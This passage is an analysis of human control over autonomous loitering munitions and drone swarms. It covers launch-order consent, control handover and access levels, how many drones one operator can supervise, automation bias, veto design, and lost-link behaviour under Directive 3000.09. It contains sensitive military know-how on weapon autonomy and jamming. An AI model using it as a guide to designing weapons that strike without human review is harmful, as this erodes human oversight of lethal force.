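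Airfields and command buildings are fixed, so planners could have set coordinates for many of these targets in advance. However, the people around them can move during the drone's flight, and LUCAS is probably slow. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* gives LUCAS's official range as 804 km and the cruising speed of a closely related target drone as 101 km/h. At that speed, a drone would take about five hours to reach a target 500 km away. The military has not published how long before the drones arrived anyone had last checked the targets in Iran.

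The Army now wants to use LUCAS and similar drones against moving targets. On the October 2026 Army panel that The Vanguard USA covered, Maj. Gen. Bernard Harrington described computer modeling of attacks that disable certain systems on a warship so that carriers or bombers can exploit the gap. Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter spoke of destroying Russia's truck-mounted Iskander missile systems. A ship traveling at 30 km/h would be 150 km away after a five-hour flight, so the coordinates set at launch would no longer locate it. Either a person must update the target in flight or software must search for it. Horowitz told Altman that nothing in principle prevents LUCAS from hitting moving targets and that its missions depend as much on software as on hardware.

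Newdick (2026) reports in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that Shield AI is adapting its Hivemind program so that one operator can direct a group of LUCAS drones. A demonstration is planned for the fall of 2026. The operator is to keep authority over strikes and be able to redirect the group or change its objectives at any time. If the drones work as described and their communications link holds, commanders could leave more decisions until after launch.

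### Is a launch order enough control?

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told Newdick that under company policy a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force. AI then helps carry out that decision, he argued, as it would after someone decides to launch a cruise missile. Tseng sells the software, but the argument doesn't depend on his interest in it. Armies have long fired shells and missiles they could not recall, and have treated the order to fire as the human decision.

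A decision made before launch can also be better than one made during flight. The commander may have a lawyer, recent imagery, a map of hospitals and an hour to think, while an operator deciding mid-flight may have ten seconds and a blurred picture. If the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, the extra approval adds little judgment, and it requires a radio link that the enemy can jam.

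But the comparison with a cruise missile holds only if a person has chosen the target, as when a LUCAS flies to an airfield. When a munition searches for trucks, the commander has approved only a description and has never seen the truck that will match it. A critic would say the commander has consented too early. In the example of six vehicles an hour, a commander who signs the 40-minute order can be almost certain that civilians will drive through the area, but doesn't know who they are or how close they will come to a target. If the munition has no link, the commander cannot withdraw consent when the situation turns out worse than expected.

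Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI for value judgments could separate legal responsibility from moral responsibility. A search for a class of targets can separate them when proportionality is judged, because the commander answers for the order but never weighed the particular strike. According to NDTV, Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon partly because it insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. Even under that requirement, a commander could claim that the launch was the final decision.

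Better guidance does not resolve the critics' objections either. Tseng claims that Shield AI's software has raised the success rate of one-way attack drones in Ukraine from one hit in ten to ten in ten. He gave no data, and a perfect record would be surprising. If he is right, a drone sent to the wrong building will also hit it nearly every time, so errors in the launch order will do more harm.

Marks told senators that he was not sure the law of armed conflict had dealt with the issue, and that the Pentagon needed to create its own framework. Existing duties settle some cases reasonably well. A launch order seems to be enough control when a commander sends a munition for five minutes to open ground that a scout has just searched, because the commander can foresee nearly everything that matters. If the munition will spend 40 minutes beside a busy road, the commander cannot foresee that much,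 so somebody should check the target before it attacks.

Some states want a treaty with binding limits on area and time, but commanders can already test their own orders. Before launch, planners can write down the worst attack that the target, area and time settings permit, such as a strike on a launcher beside a farmhouse, in the last minute of the search, with a family in the yard. If the commander would not approve that strike, the limits are too wide.

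## Controlling one or many systems in flight

A commander's limits still apply after launch, but someone may have to point the drone's camera, shrink its search area, approve a target or call off an attack. That person often did not launch the drone and may be watching several other drones at once.

### Passing control from one unit to another

In the simplest arrangement, the crew that launches a drone also controls it, as Black Hawk crews did at Fort A.P. Hill in June 2026. But a helicopter crew has other work and may have to leave before the drone finishes its search, and the troops who need the video are often on the ground or in a distant headquarters. The crew may then hand control of the drone to someone else, as program staff did in the Morocco tests.

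NATO's standard for drone control stations, STANAG 4586, defines handover as passing control of a drone or its payload from one control station to another, transferring control of the data link, or both. A separate entry covers the transfer of an aircraft from one "controlling authority" to another. The data link, the controls and the authority to use them can therefore be transferred at different times.

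Suppose a helicopter crew gives an infantry company the link and controls of an armed drone, while a division headquarters keeps the authority to approve strikes. The company can steer the drone into a vehicle it has no permission to attack. It is just as bad if the company has the authority but the helicopter still holds the link, because the company can then order an abort that never reaches the drone.

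Each crew may also believe that the other is watching. This could appear in the logs as a stretch of flight during which nobody answered the drone's prompts. To prevent this, the receiving crew can bring up the drone's video, confirm that both crews mean the same aircraft, read back its limits and take control before the launching crew releases it. Blocking any attack until the handover is complete would be sensible.

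A headquarters can use a drone's information without controlling the drone. Miller (2026) reports in *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* that in March 2026 an Apache launched a drone that connected directly with the Army's Fires Center of Excellence. Air-launched drones and other aircraft at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona located and identified targets. Analysts and commanders at Fort Sill in Oklahoma assessed the data and directed simulated long-range fires. Miller does not say whether anyone at Fort Sill could steer the drone, but they did not need to, because coordinates were enough for a strike order. The person flying the drone and the person deciding to use force may be in different states, and only one of them may have seen the video.

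### Five levels of access

The standard, which NATO members ratified in 2002, divides access to a drone into five levels. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* lists them, and a slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels* shows that levels 3 to 5 each add to the level below.

| Level | What the unit can do | Example with a launched scout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the payload's data indirectly | A brigade gets images that the helicopter crew forwards |
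| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | A platoon watches live video but cannot move the camera |
| 3 | Also control the payload | The platoon points the camera while the aircrew flies the drone |
| 4 | Also control the drone's flight, but not launch or recovery | The platoon changes the route or search area |
| 5 | Also launch and recover the drone | The platoon runs the whole flight |

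These levels suit drones that return after a flight. Munitions are not recovered, so once one is in the air, a unit with level 4 access has as much control over it as a unit with level 5 access.

Weapons complicate level 3 as well. NATO counts weapons as payloads, and the standard's third edition includes messages for controlling them. Payload control could mean aiming one drone's camera or releasing another's bomb. With a loitering munition, the aircraft itself is the weapon, so controlling its flight may be enough to carry out an attack.

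A level describes what a unit's equipment can do without specifying what its soldiers are allowed to do. According to NATO, levels 3 to 5 assume that a unit other than the drone's own will operate the drone or its payload, but the standard doesn't cover the operators' skill or the procedures they should follow. Two allies could therefore comply fully with the standard and still disagree about who may order a strike.

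Commanders also have to decide how much access to give each unit. If only one crew can steer a drone, it won't receive conflicting orders, but a platoon that sees a family beside the target has to radio that crew and hope the crew responds in time. Level 4 access would let the platoon stop the attack itself, but also redirect it. None of the five levels lets a unit stop an attack without also letting it start one. Such a level would be useful for armed drones, because a mistaken abort usually wastes a munition, while a mistaken attack can kill people.

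### When the carrier has no crew

Some carriers are themselves drones, such as the Gray Eagle in the Army's 2019 test and the uncrewed wingman aircraft that the Air Force plans to use. NATO calls anything such an aircraft drops a "dispensing payload", whether a weapon or a remote sensor.

A helicopter's crew can decide not to launch a munition because the weather has changed or friendly troops have moved. When the carrier is uncrewed, a remote operator can make that decision, or planners can set a condition in advance, such as releasing a munition whenever the carrier detects an air-defense radar. With a preset condition, people delegate to software both the launch and whatever the munition does afterward.

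The second step also lengthens the time between the last human decision and the strike. If a carrier flies for three hours before releasing a munition that searches for 40 minutes, the munition could strike three hours and 40 minutes after the last human approval. If six civilian vehicles enter the search area each hour, planners should expect 22 to enter in that time.

Dividing tasks between two machines can also obscure who picked the target. Suppose software on the carrier finds a truck, calculates its coordinates and sends them to a munition. The munition alone looks semi-autonomous because it only flies to the coordinates it received. But no operator selected the truck, so the carrier and munition together appear to meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Reviewers would have to examine both machines together to notice this.

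A reasonable argument for uncrewed carriers is that a remote operator can let the carrier wait and may have better maps and intelligence, while a helicopter crew under fire has a strong incentive to launch quickly and leave. That advantage lasts only as long as the operator keeps the release decision and has a working link. The operator also has more to watch, since two carriers with four drones each make ten aircraft.

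### How many drones can one person supervise?

A person who steers a drone by hand can do little else. Supervising is different, because the drone flies itself and needs attention only now and then. Researchers who study ground robots estimate how many a person can supervise with a formula called fan-out:

N = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to it. If each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others while the first flies alone, for a total of N = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones.

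Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this figure is too high because drones have to wait. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

N = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, N falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4.

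Even the lower figure is an upper limit. In the original example, an operator with seven drones is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy 57% of the time and five about 71%, so four or five is more realistic than seven, even if no drone ever has to wait.

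The original formula also assumes that only one drone needs attention at a time. If each of the seven needs attention a seventh of the time, independently and at random, then whenever one needs attention there is a 60% chance that at least one of the other six does too. The chance rises once a backlog forms.

Neglect time also changes during a mission. An operator might safely ignore a scout for ten minutes while it flies to the search area, then need to watch its video continuously once it finds something. A crew that copes easily with seven drones in transit could be overwhelmed if three of them find possible targets at the same time. Planners can reduce this risk by staggering arrival times.

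Some researchers find that fan-out is not too optimistic. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematical analysis and simulations of robots surveying an area to show that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. The result depends on how much the interaction and neglect times vary and on the order in which the person attends to the robots.

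The estimates differ partly because waiting affects some robots more than others. A survey robot can stop and lose only time. An aircraft keeps burning fuel, and a munition that will attack unless somebody stops it cannot be left waiting for an operator. The higher estimates may be reasonable for a group of scouts searching a valley, but not for munitions whose operator is supposed to check every target.

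### A simulation with a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses. Nine were military officers or trainees, and none had operational drone experience. The drones began with assigned targets and routes. Participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and answer questions from a simulated superior. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

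Participants worked with one of four kinds of computer support, three people to each:

- a written schedule
- a colored timeline
- a timeline with warnings about busy periods and advice on avoiding them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds

The drones mostly waited because nobody had noticed that they needed help. This unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds spent in a queue behind another drone. Unnoticed waiting made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The participants weren't busy with anything else during those periods. Some forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger area.

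When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the number of drones one person could manage fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the computer support. The drop was 36% with the software that fired by itself. Automating the arming and firing saved work, but participants still overlooked drones that needed help.

The advice on busy periods backfired in the harder session, where participants who received it fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. This suggests that planners should stagger arrivals before launch rather than leave an operator to rearrange them in flight.

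Only three people used each kind of support, so differences between the groups could easily reflect the individuals rather than the support. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays, not how often participants vetoed a wrong shot, so their results can't establish whether 30 seconds is long enough to judge a target. The results show, however, that an operator with nothing else to do can miss a problem for much longer than 30 seconds.

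### The OFFSET trials

A far larger test seems to support the opposite conclusion. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, or OFFSET, in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

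Their team, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, had about 200 real vehicles and could add simulated ones. A "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could select a building and order the swarm to survey it. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. The team had prepared much of each mission beforehand, in phases that the commander started when conditions seemed right. Adams compared this to a quarterback calling a play, according to Oregon State University.

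At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the researchers estimated the commanders' workload from wearable sensors that recorded signs such as heart rate variability, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, made every five seconds, 3.2% were in the overload range, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the longest continuous overload in one part of a mission lasted three minutes and 35 seconds.

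OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm through an outdoor mission, including when vehicles fail or lose contact. The fan-out formula doesn't contradict this, because it applies to vehicles that each need individual attention. The OFFSET commander mostly gave orders to groups and let software control the individual vehicles.

The workload figures are weaker evidence. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier might be overloaded much more often. The sensors did not measure visual workload, so the researchers estimated it with a model, and they had trained the rest of their estimating software on a different task.

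The swarm's recognition task was also unusually easy, because the drones' cameras only had to read printed tags that stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. Nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a truck carried rockets, so the study provides little evidence of how well one person could check targets for 100 armed drones. A three-and-a-half-minute overload may not matter while scouts photograph buildings, but seven 30-second veto periods could pass in that time.

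The phrase "one person" can also understate how many people a swarm needs. In the Fort Campbell trials, other people changed the batteries and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that the scenario had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles in an OFFSET team: a commander who followed the mission, an operator who turned the plan into orders for the swarm, an engineer who monitored the network and the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer, and field support staff. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate a fault or take over a single vehicle. If an army cut the other jobs because a study found that one person was enough, the operator would have to do that work too.

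### When the number of drones changes

The number of expendable drones under an operator's control rarely stays the same for long. Each strike removes one, the enemy shoots some down, and a handover may add several at once. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tests how such changes affect the operator.

Across two studies, 34 volunteers recruited online watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to report its color and rate their workload from one to seven. In one study, 16 people watched between four and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two. In the other, 18 people watched between eight and 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

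After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had been at the lower level all along. After a small increase, they tended to report a slightly lower workload. Both effects disappeared with larger changes. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but when the number rose by eight or more, people named the missing drone's color less accurately.

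Losing one drone from a group may therefore reduce an operator's workload less than a commander expects, and handing over eight drones at once could be riskier than handing them over in pairs. However, the task was much simpler than controlling a weapon, and the differences in workload were modest. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often detect a missing drone. A unit could repeat the experiment cheaply with trained soldiers and realistic targets before deciding how to pass groups of drones between crews.

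### What soldiers did at Joint Base Lewis-McChord

The Army tested its short-range launched effects with soldiers from ordinary infantry, artillery and aviation units at Joint Base Lewis-McChord from 4 to 22 August 2025, with support from special operations troops. The soldiers began in a classroom, learned to operate and maintain the drones, and then used them in field scenarios (Ryan, 2025, *Groundbreaking Launched Effects Demonstration Marks Key Step in U.S. Army Modernization Strategy*). They fitted everything they needed into a Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck, and launched the drones from it (Daugherty, 2025, *Advancing Army Innovation*).

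The soldiers liked what they used. One sergeant told Ryan that he could take the equipment back to his unit and teach others. Staff Sgt. Ian Wilcox, an artilleryman, told Daugherty that the drones' "high level of autonomy reduces manpower requirements". A scout platoon leader, 1st Lt. Zachary Glenn, said that soldiers of almost any specialty could use them. These comments are useful evidence that ordinary soldiers can learn the systems quickly, but less useful for assessing whether they can judge targets well, which usually takes longer to learn than launching a drone.

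Yuma Proving Ground sent replicas of military vehicles, self-propelled howitzers and air-defense guns, along with staff to simulate enemy radar signals, according to Schauer (2025), in *US Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*. Schauer doesn't mention civilian vehicles among the targets or describe soldiers controlling a "wolfpack" at the demonstration.

Daugherty reports that the systems met every requirement, including autonomy, which he calls vital to limiting user error, but he gives no error rates. The Army's accounts also omit how many drones each soldier controlled, how often anyone changed or stopped an attack, and whether one unit handed a drone to another. These details would make Wilcox's claim about manpower easier to assess, because a drone that needs fewer people to fly it may still need as many to check what it finds.

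In the March 2026 experiment, soldiers from the Army's 1st Armored Division controlled three Cobalt drones "from a single point", according to Miller. He doesn't say how many soldiers were at that point, so the ratio was at most three drones per person and may have been lower.

### Automation bias

When software recommends a target, the operator may accept it without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead the operator to approve a wrong target because the software labeled it a target, or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning.

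Some participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation showed something close to automation bias. They focused too much on following the computer's scheduling advice and lost track of their drones. But the software never recommended a wrong target, so the simulation did not test automation bias directly. Misplaced trust could have caused some of the unnoticed waits, but so could boredom or fatigue.

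Trusting software is reasonable when nearly every alert has been correct, and checking each one carefully is tedious and seems pointless. But the same trust can cause mistakes when the soldier moves to a place where fewer alerts are correct. In the earlier invented example, 99% of the software's alerts were real on a nearly empty range, but only 48% were real in a town. A soldier who trained on that range would have learned to approve almost every alert, and about half of those approvals would be wrong in the town.

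Checking makes a large difference in the town, where the software flags nine targets and about ten harmless objects. If an operator approves all nine targets and rejects eight of the ten harmless objects, the unit makes 11 attacks, two of them mistaken. An operator who has learned to trust the software and rejects only two of the harmless objects would allow eight mistaken attacks out of 17. The munition, software and rules are the same in both cases, and a person approves every attack.

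Trainers can test whether operators check the software's alerts by adding civilian vehicles, decoys and deliberately wrong labels to exercises, then counting how many the operators reject. Commanders can also compare rejection rates with the software's expected error rate. If about half the alerts in a town are expected to be false and operators reject one in twenty, they probably aren't checking. Showing operators their own results would help more than reminding them to be careful.

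### Telling a real veto from a nominal one

A veto gives an operator control only if the operator could realistically use it. This depends on how much time the operator has, what the screen shows, and whether an order to stop will halt the attack.

| | Real veto | Nominal veto |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to inspect this target, even when several alerts arrive together | Enough to press a button |
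| Information | A recent image, the surroundings, and what the software may have missed | A label, a score and coordinates |
| Power | The operator may stop the attack without asking anyone, and the order arrives in time | The operator needs permission, or the munition can no longer respond |

One person supervising several munitions may not have time to inspect every target. Suppose that four munitions send attack requests at the same moment, and each attack goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator objects. If inspecting a target takes 20 seconds, the operator can inspect one and get halfway through the next before the time expires. Two of the four attacks then go ahead without anyone looking at the target, although a log would still record that an operator was present and did not object.

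This would not happen if each munition kept circling by default until somebody approved its attack. The same operator could then inspect all four targets in 80 seconds. Some targets would escape, and a munition short of fuel might be wasted. Those losses may be too great when a missile is about to hit a ship, but they are easier to accept when the target is a parked truck.

Better information can't always make up for a lack of time. A live image shows the operator much more than coordinates do, but it takes longer to study. The most useful display would draw attention to whatever might change the decision, such as people nearby, an old image or a second label that fits almost as well. A high confidence score in large type would do the opposite by encouraging the operator to agree.

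To stop an attack, the operator must be able to reach the munition while it still has enough height and fuel to turn away safely, and must know when it will be too late. The operator must also feel free to give the order. A sergeant who expects a reprimand for every lost target will hesitate, and if the munition attacks by default, hesitating has the same effect as approving the attack.

Before a mission, units can test whether an operator can stop a mistaken attack in time. An instructor inserts an obviously wrong target while the operator is handling a normal number of drones. If the operator usually fails to stop the attack in time, the commander can assign fewer drones, lengthen the veto period or require approval for every attack.

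### Does common control make the job easier?

The Army argues that a single way of controlling many kinds of drones will save soldiers work. Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs heads the office that buys its autonomous systems. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, he says the Army has been leaving units to make separate systems work together. He wants to deliver complete packages "so that the integration burden is not on the unit itself" and to let a unit direct drones much as it directs a formation of soldiers. A briefing from his office lists "autonomous launched effects with common control" among its aims, according to the U.S. Army.

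Critics who want meaningful human control over every use of force fear that as each operator takes on more drones, they will have no time to examine the software's recommendations and will approve them by default.

Both sides can be right, because they are describing different burdens. The Army wants to reduce the work of connecting radios, learning several sets of controls and entering routes. The critics are worried about the work of judging targets. Even with a common screen, a soldier needs time to decide whether the people beside a truck are fighters or civilians.

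The effect of common control depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If it cuts interaction time in the earlier example from 20 seconds to ten, the fan-out estimate rises from seven drones to 13. Assigning all 13 would keep the operator fully occupied, with half as long for each interaction. If the commander stays at seven, the operator is busy only 54% of the time and has room to study a doubtful target.

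Some Army statements suggest that it will want more drones and faster attacks. Lt. Col. Hunter Gray, the launched effects manager, describes the drones as moving from "tools" to "teammates". Marino reports that this change will speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Army also plans to expand its missile control system from six simultaneous engagements to as many as 20. Most of the time saved could come from flying and reporting, which would not weaken anyone's control. But the operator's check is also part of the kill chain, and it is one of the easiest parts to shorten.

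The Army could test the critics' claim by recording how many drones each operator supervises, how long operators look at a target before approving it, and how many planted errors they catch. If operators with common controls supervise more drones and catch as many errors as before, the Army will have good evidence against the claim. If they catch fewer, common control will have weakened supervision of attacks even though it made the drones easier to operate.

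## What happens when the link is jammed or lost

An operator can veto an attack only while the munition can still receive the order. The link is lost when the operator and the munition can no longer exchange data, which may last a second or the rest of the flight. During that time, the software follows instructions that designers and planners gave it before launch. They therefore decide what the munition will do without knowing when or where it will lose contact.

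Jamming can block one direction of the link and leave the other working. If the munition can't receive signals but still sends video, the operator can watch it dive toward the wrong truck but cannot intervene. When only the video is blocked, an abort order may still arrive, but the operator can't see whether one is needed.

### Why links fail

A radio signal weakens as it spreads, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can also block the signal. Over flat terrain, the earth blocks the signal between a ground antenna and a drone flying at 100 meters once they are about 45 km apart, less than half the 100 km that Alderman gives for medium-range launched effects. Flying low hides a drone from enemy radar but also reduces the distance at which the earth blocks its signal.

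A jammer's signal only has to be stronger than the operator's when it reaches the drone's receiver. If the carrier is 40 km behind the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 4 km ahead, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Better antennas and frequent changes of frequency reduce this advantage but do not remove it.

An expendable aircraft is likely to have all these problems at once. The Army sends it forward so that the carrier can stay back, which puts the drone near the enemy's jammers and far from its operator. If the carrier is a helicopter hiding behind a hill, the hill is also between its antenna and the drone. A small, cheap airframe has little room or power for a strong transmitter, and a satellite terminal can cost a large fraction of the drone's price. Even the Switchblade 600, which is larger than the Switchblade 300, reaches its full range only if one operator hands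 control to another who has a second long-range antenna.

CSIS calls dependence on a continuous link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. It writes that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course without the link.

### Ten seconds without a link

A short outage can be enough to make a veto useless. The Switchblade 600 dives at about 185 km/h, or 51 meters per second:

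distance in 10 seconds = 185 ÷ 3.6 × 10 ≈ 510 meters

The operator of a Switchblade 300 can cancel an attack until about four seconds before impact. Suppose the faster munition has the same cutoff. The operator sees a child beside the target 12 seconds before impact, when the munition is about 620 meters away, and orders an abort just as the link fails. When the link returns ten seconds later, the munition is about 100 meters from the target and can no longer turn away.

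American operators reportedly waved off Switchblade 300s more than a dozen times in the weapon's early years to avoid killing civilians, and each wave-off depended on the order reaching the munition.

An outage is even more dangerous if the munition attacks by default, as in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, because an operator who objects then cannot prevent the attack. Designers can reverse this default by letting the munition attack only while it keeps receiving confirmation that the operator can still stop it. But an enemy could then protect its vehicles by jamming the link.

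Planners also have to decide how long a gap must last before the software treats the link as lost. With a ten-second limit, a diving munition covers half a kilometer before its lost-link behavior begins. A one-second limit might cause it to abandon a search every time it banks and its antenna points the wrong way. A long limit during transit and a short one during an attack would make more sense than a single setting.

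### What the software can do next

Designers can choose among several behaviors, each of which gives up some military value and accepts some danger.

| Behavior | Military value lost | Danger accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the carrier or a recovery point | The target and the rest of the search | The drone may lead the enemy to the carrier or bring a live warhead back toward friendly troops |
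| Wait for the link | Fuel, time and perhaps surprise | The enemy may shoot it down, and the last human look at the target gets older |
| Land or self-destruct | The munition and the target | People may find a live warhead, or debris may fall on them |
| Continue to an approved target | Little if the target is fixed, more if it can move | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians arrive |
| Search for a new target | Least, if the recognition software works | No person has chosen the object it hits |

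Returning when the link is lost makes sense for a scout, which can bring back recordings that never reached the operator, but rarely for a munition. An armed Altius with 75 minutes of endurance that loses its link after flying outward for 40 minutes does not have enough fuel to get back. Jamming may also have disrupted the satellite navigation it needs to find its way.

Waiting is often a sensible first step, because many outages are short and climbing a little may restore the link. But planners must still choose what the munition does if the link is still down when its fuel runs low.

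Landing or self-destruction gives the strongest assurance that a munition will not make an unapproved attack. A Switchblade operator can detonate the warhead in midair, and a designer could make the munition do so automatically after losing contact. Self-destruction over empty desert mainly wastes money, but over a town the fragments could injure the people the abort was meant to protect, so planners need to choose disposal areas in advance.

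A munition that loses its link and continues to an approved target preserves most of the strike's value if the target cannot move. The danger depends largely on how long ago someone last observed the target area. A munition that loses contact three seconds before hitting a radar poses much less risk than one that flies on for an hour toward a building.

Searching for a new target keeps a munition useful when its original target has gone, but software then selects the target instead of an operator. If the software starts a search whenever the link fails, the munition has an autonomous mode, even if an operator picks every target while the link works.

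Jamming will often affect several drones at once, so planners have to consider what the whole group would do. Eight returning scouts could arrive over the carrier together. If eight munitions all continue to the same approved target, some could strike it long after the first has destroyed it, when rescuers may be there.

Designers can also combine behaviors. A munition might wait two minutes, continue to its approved target if it can arrive within its time limit, and otherwise fly to a disposal area. The crew must know this sequence for every type of drone it launches, especially if different types share one control screen. An instructor can test this by cutting the link without warning during an exercise and asking the crew to predict what each drone will do.

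### When the link comes back

When a link returns, another decision is whether to restore any permission the system has lost. An article from the Modern War Institute considers what evidence should restore a permission that a system correctly lost because the evidence behind it got worse. The article warns that in a contested electromagnetic environment, "recovery itself can be manipulated". An enemy that can interrupt a link may also be able to influence when it seems to recover.

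Even when the link really has been restored, an earlier approval to attack may be out of date. For example, an operator might approve an attack on a truck and then lose the link for four minutes, during which the truck may stop outside a clinic. The munition would still have the approval in its memory when it regained contact. It would be safer if the operator could stop an attack as soon as the link returned, but the munition could attack only after a person had looked at the target again. Under heavy jamming, this rule might prevent the munition from ever attacking, because the link would keep failing before anyone finished looking.

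### The directive's rule on lost communications

The Pentagon once had an explicit rule on this for semi-autonomous weapons aboard, or integrated with, uncrewed platforms. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of Directive 3000.09, barred such a weapon from selecting and engaging a target when communications degraded or failed, unless the target had been "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

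That sentence does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which canceled and replaced the 2012 text and is still the latest public version. Quoting the old sentence as current policy is therefore a mistake.

The deletion changes less than it seems to. Senior officials could already approve a weapon that did not meet the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 text, a munition with a fallback search mode counts as autonomous and also needs senior approval, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

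But the old sentence was easier to apply. A tester could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything that nobody had chosen. Reviewers now have to infer the same answer from a definition based on what a weapon is "intended" to do. A program office could call its munition semi-autonomous because operators normally pick the targets, while overlooking a fallback search mode that a programmer added to cope with jamming.

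The old rule was also unclear about some launched effects. It applied to weapons aboard or integrated with uncrewed platforms, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that included a munition fired from a crewed Apache.

The 2023 text still requires a weapon to stop or get operator input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. A munition with no link cannot get input, so in that case it must stop. The requirement applies only when the weapon cannot stay within those limits, so a jammed munition that still has 20 minutes left and is inside its permitted area can carry on toward its selected target.

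Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement and that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the 2012 measures had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while the 2023 measures must "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which he calls a softer requirement. He does not mention the deleted sentence on communications in his notes on the most significant changes.

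The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure". Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes the ability to stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Together, these definitions suggest that operators should be able to stop such a weapon even when jamming causes the failure. A radio command alone cannot do that, so the weapon would need another channel or instructions to stop when it loses contact. Reviewers would have to raise the question because the directive does not spell this out.

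Horowitz, who worked on the policy revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no dramatic change in the fundamental policy, though it criticized some revisions. It noted that the drafters had replaced "shall", which signals an obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official attributed this to the department's style guide.

In his June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego said the directive's procedures ensure that weapons operate within geographic limits and "allow for termination". A revised directive could make that assurance easier to test by restoring the deleted sentence and extending it to munitions launched from crewed aircraft.

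### Holding a lock and choosing another target

If the link fails, the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to keep steering toward the object the operator chose. If the software loses that object and attacks a similar one, it has selected a new target. A video of the impact may look the same in both cases.

The software has the most difficulty when it loses sight of the target and tries to find it again. Suppose an operator picks the second truck in a convoy moving at 50 km/h, with 70 meters between trucks. Smoke then hides the road for five seconds, during which each truck moves about 70 meters. When the smoke clears, the third truck is where the second was, and software that returns to the same place in the image will hit it. The software may find the right truck if it predicts the second truck's movement, unless the driver braked.

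Whether this counts as a new selection depends on what the operator chose. If the operator selected the whole convoy, which counts as a particular formation, the directive permits a strike on any of its trucks. If the operator selected only the second truck because the others carried prisoners, a strike on the third is a serious error. The control screen should show clearly which of these the operator has selected, because a box drawn around one truck could reasonably mean either.

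A strict design would end the attack if the software lost the target for more than a moment and no operator could confirm it again. A looser design would accept the best match nearby, and the munition would gradually become one that searches for targets, even though no one had switched it to a search mode. Testers can check for this by hiding the chosen vehicle during the dive, placing a similar one beside it and recording which one the munition hits.

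### What jamming changed in Ukraine

Jamming probably caused most drone losses in the first years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In spring 2023, Ukrainian officers said they were losing 10,000 drones a month to Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine gradually used the Switchblade 300 less as Russia improved its jamming and air defenses.

First-person-view drones are especially vulnerable to losing their link near the end of a flight. As the drone descends, the ground starts to block its signal, and the vehicle it is approaching may carry a jammer. The pilot can lose the video feed a few hundred meters from the target, when small steering errors matter most. Ukrainian developers responded with terminal guidance, which needs no radio link once the pilot has selected a target.

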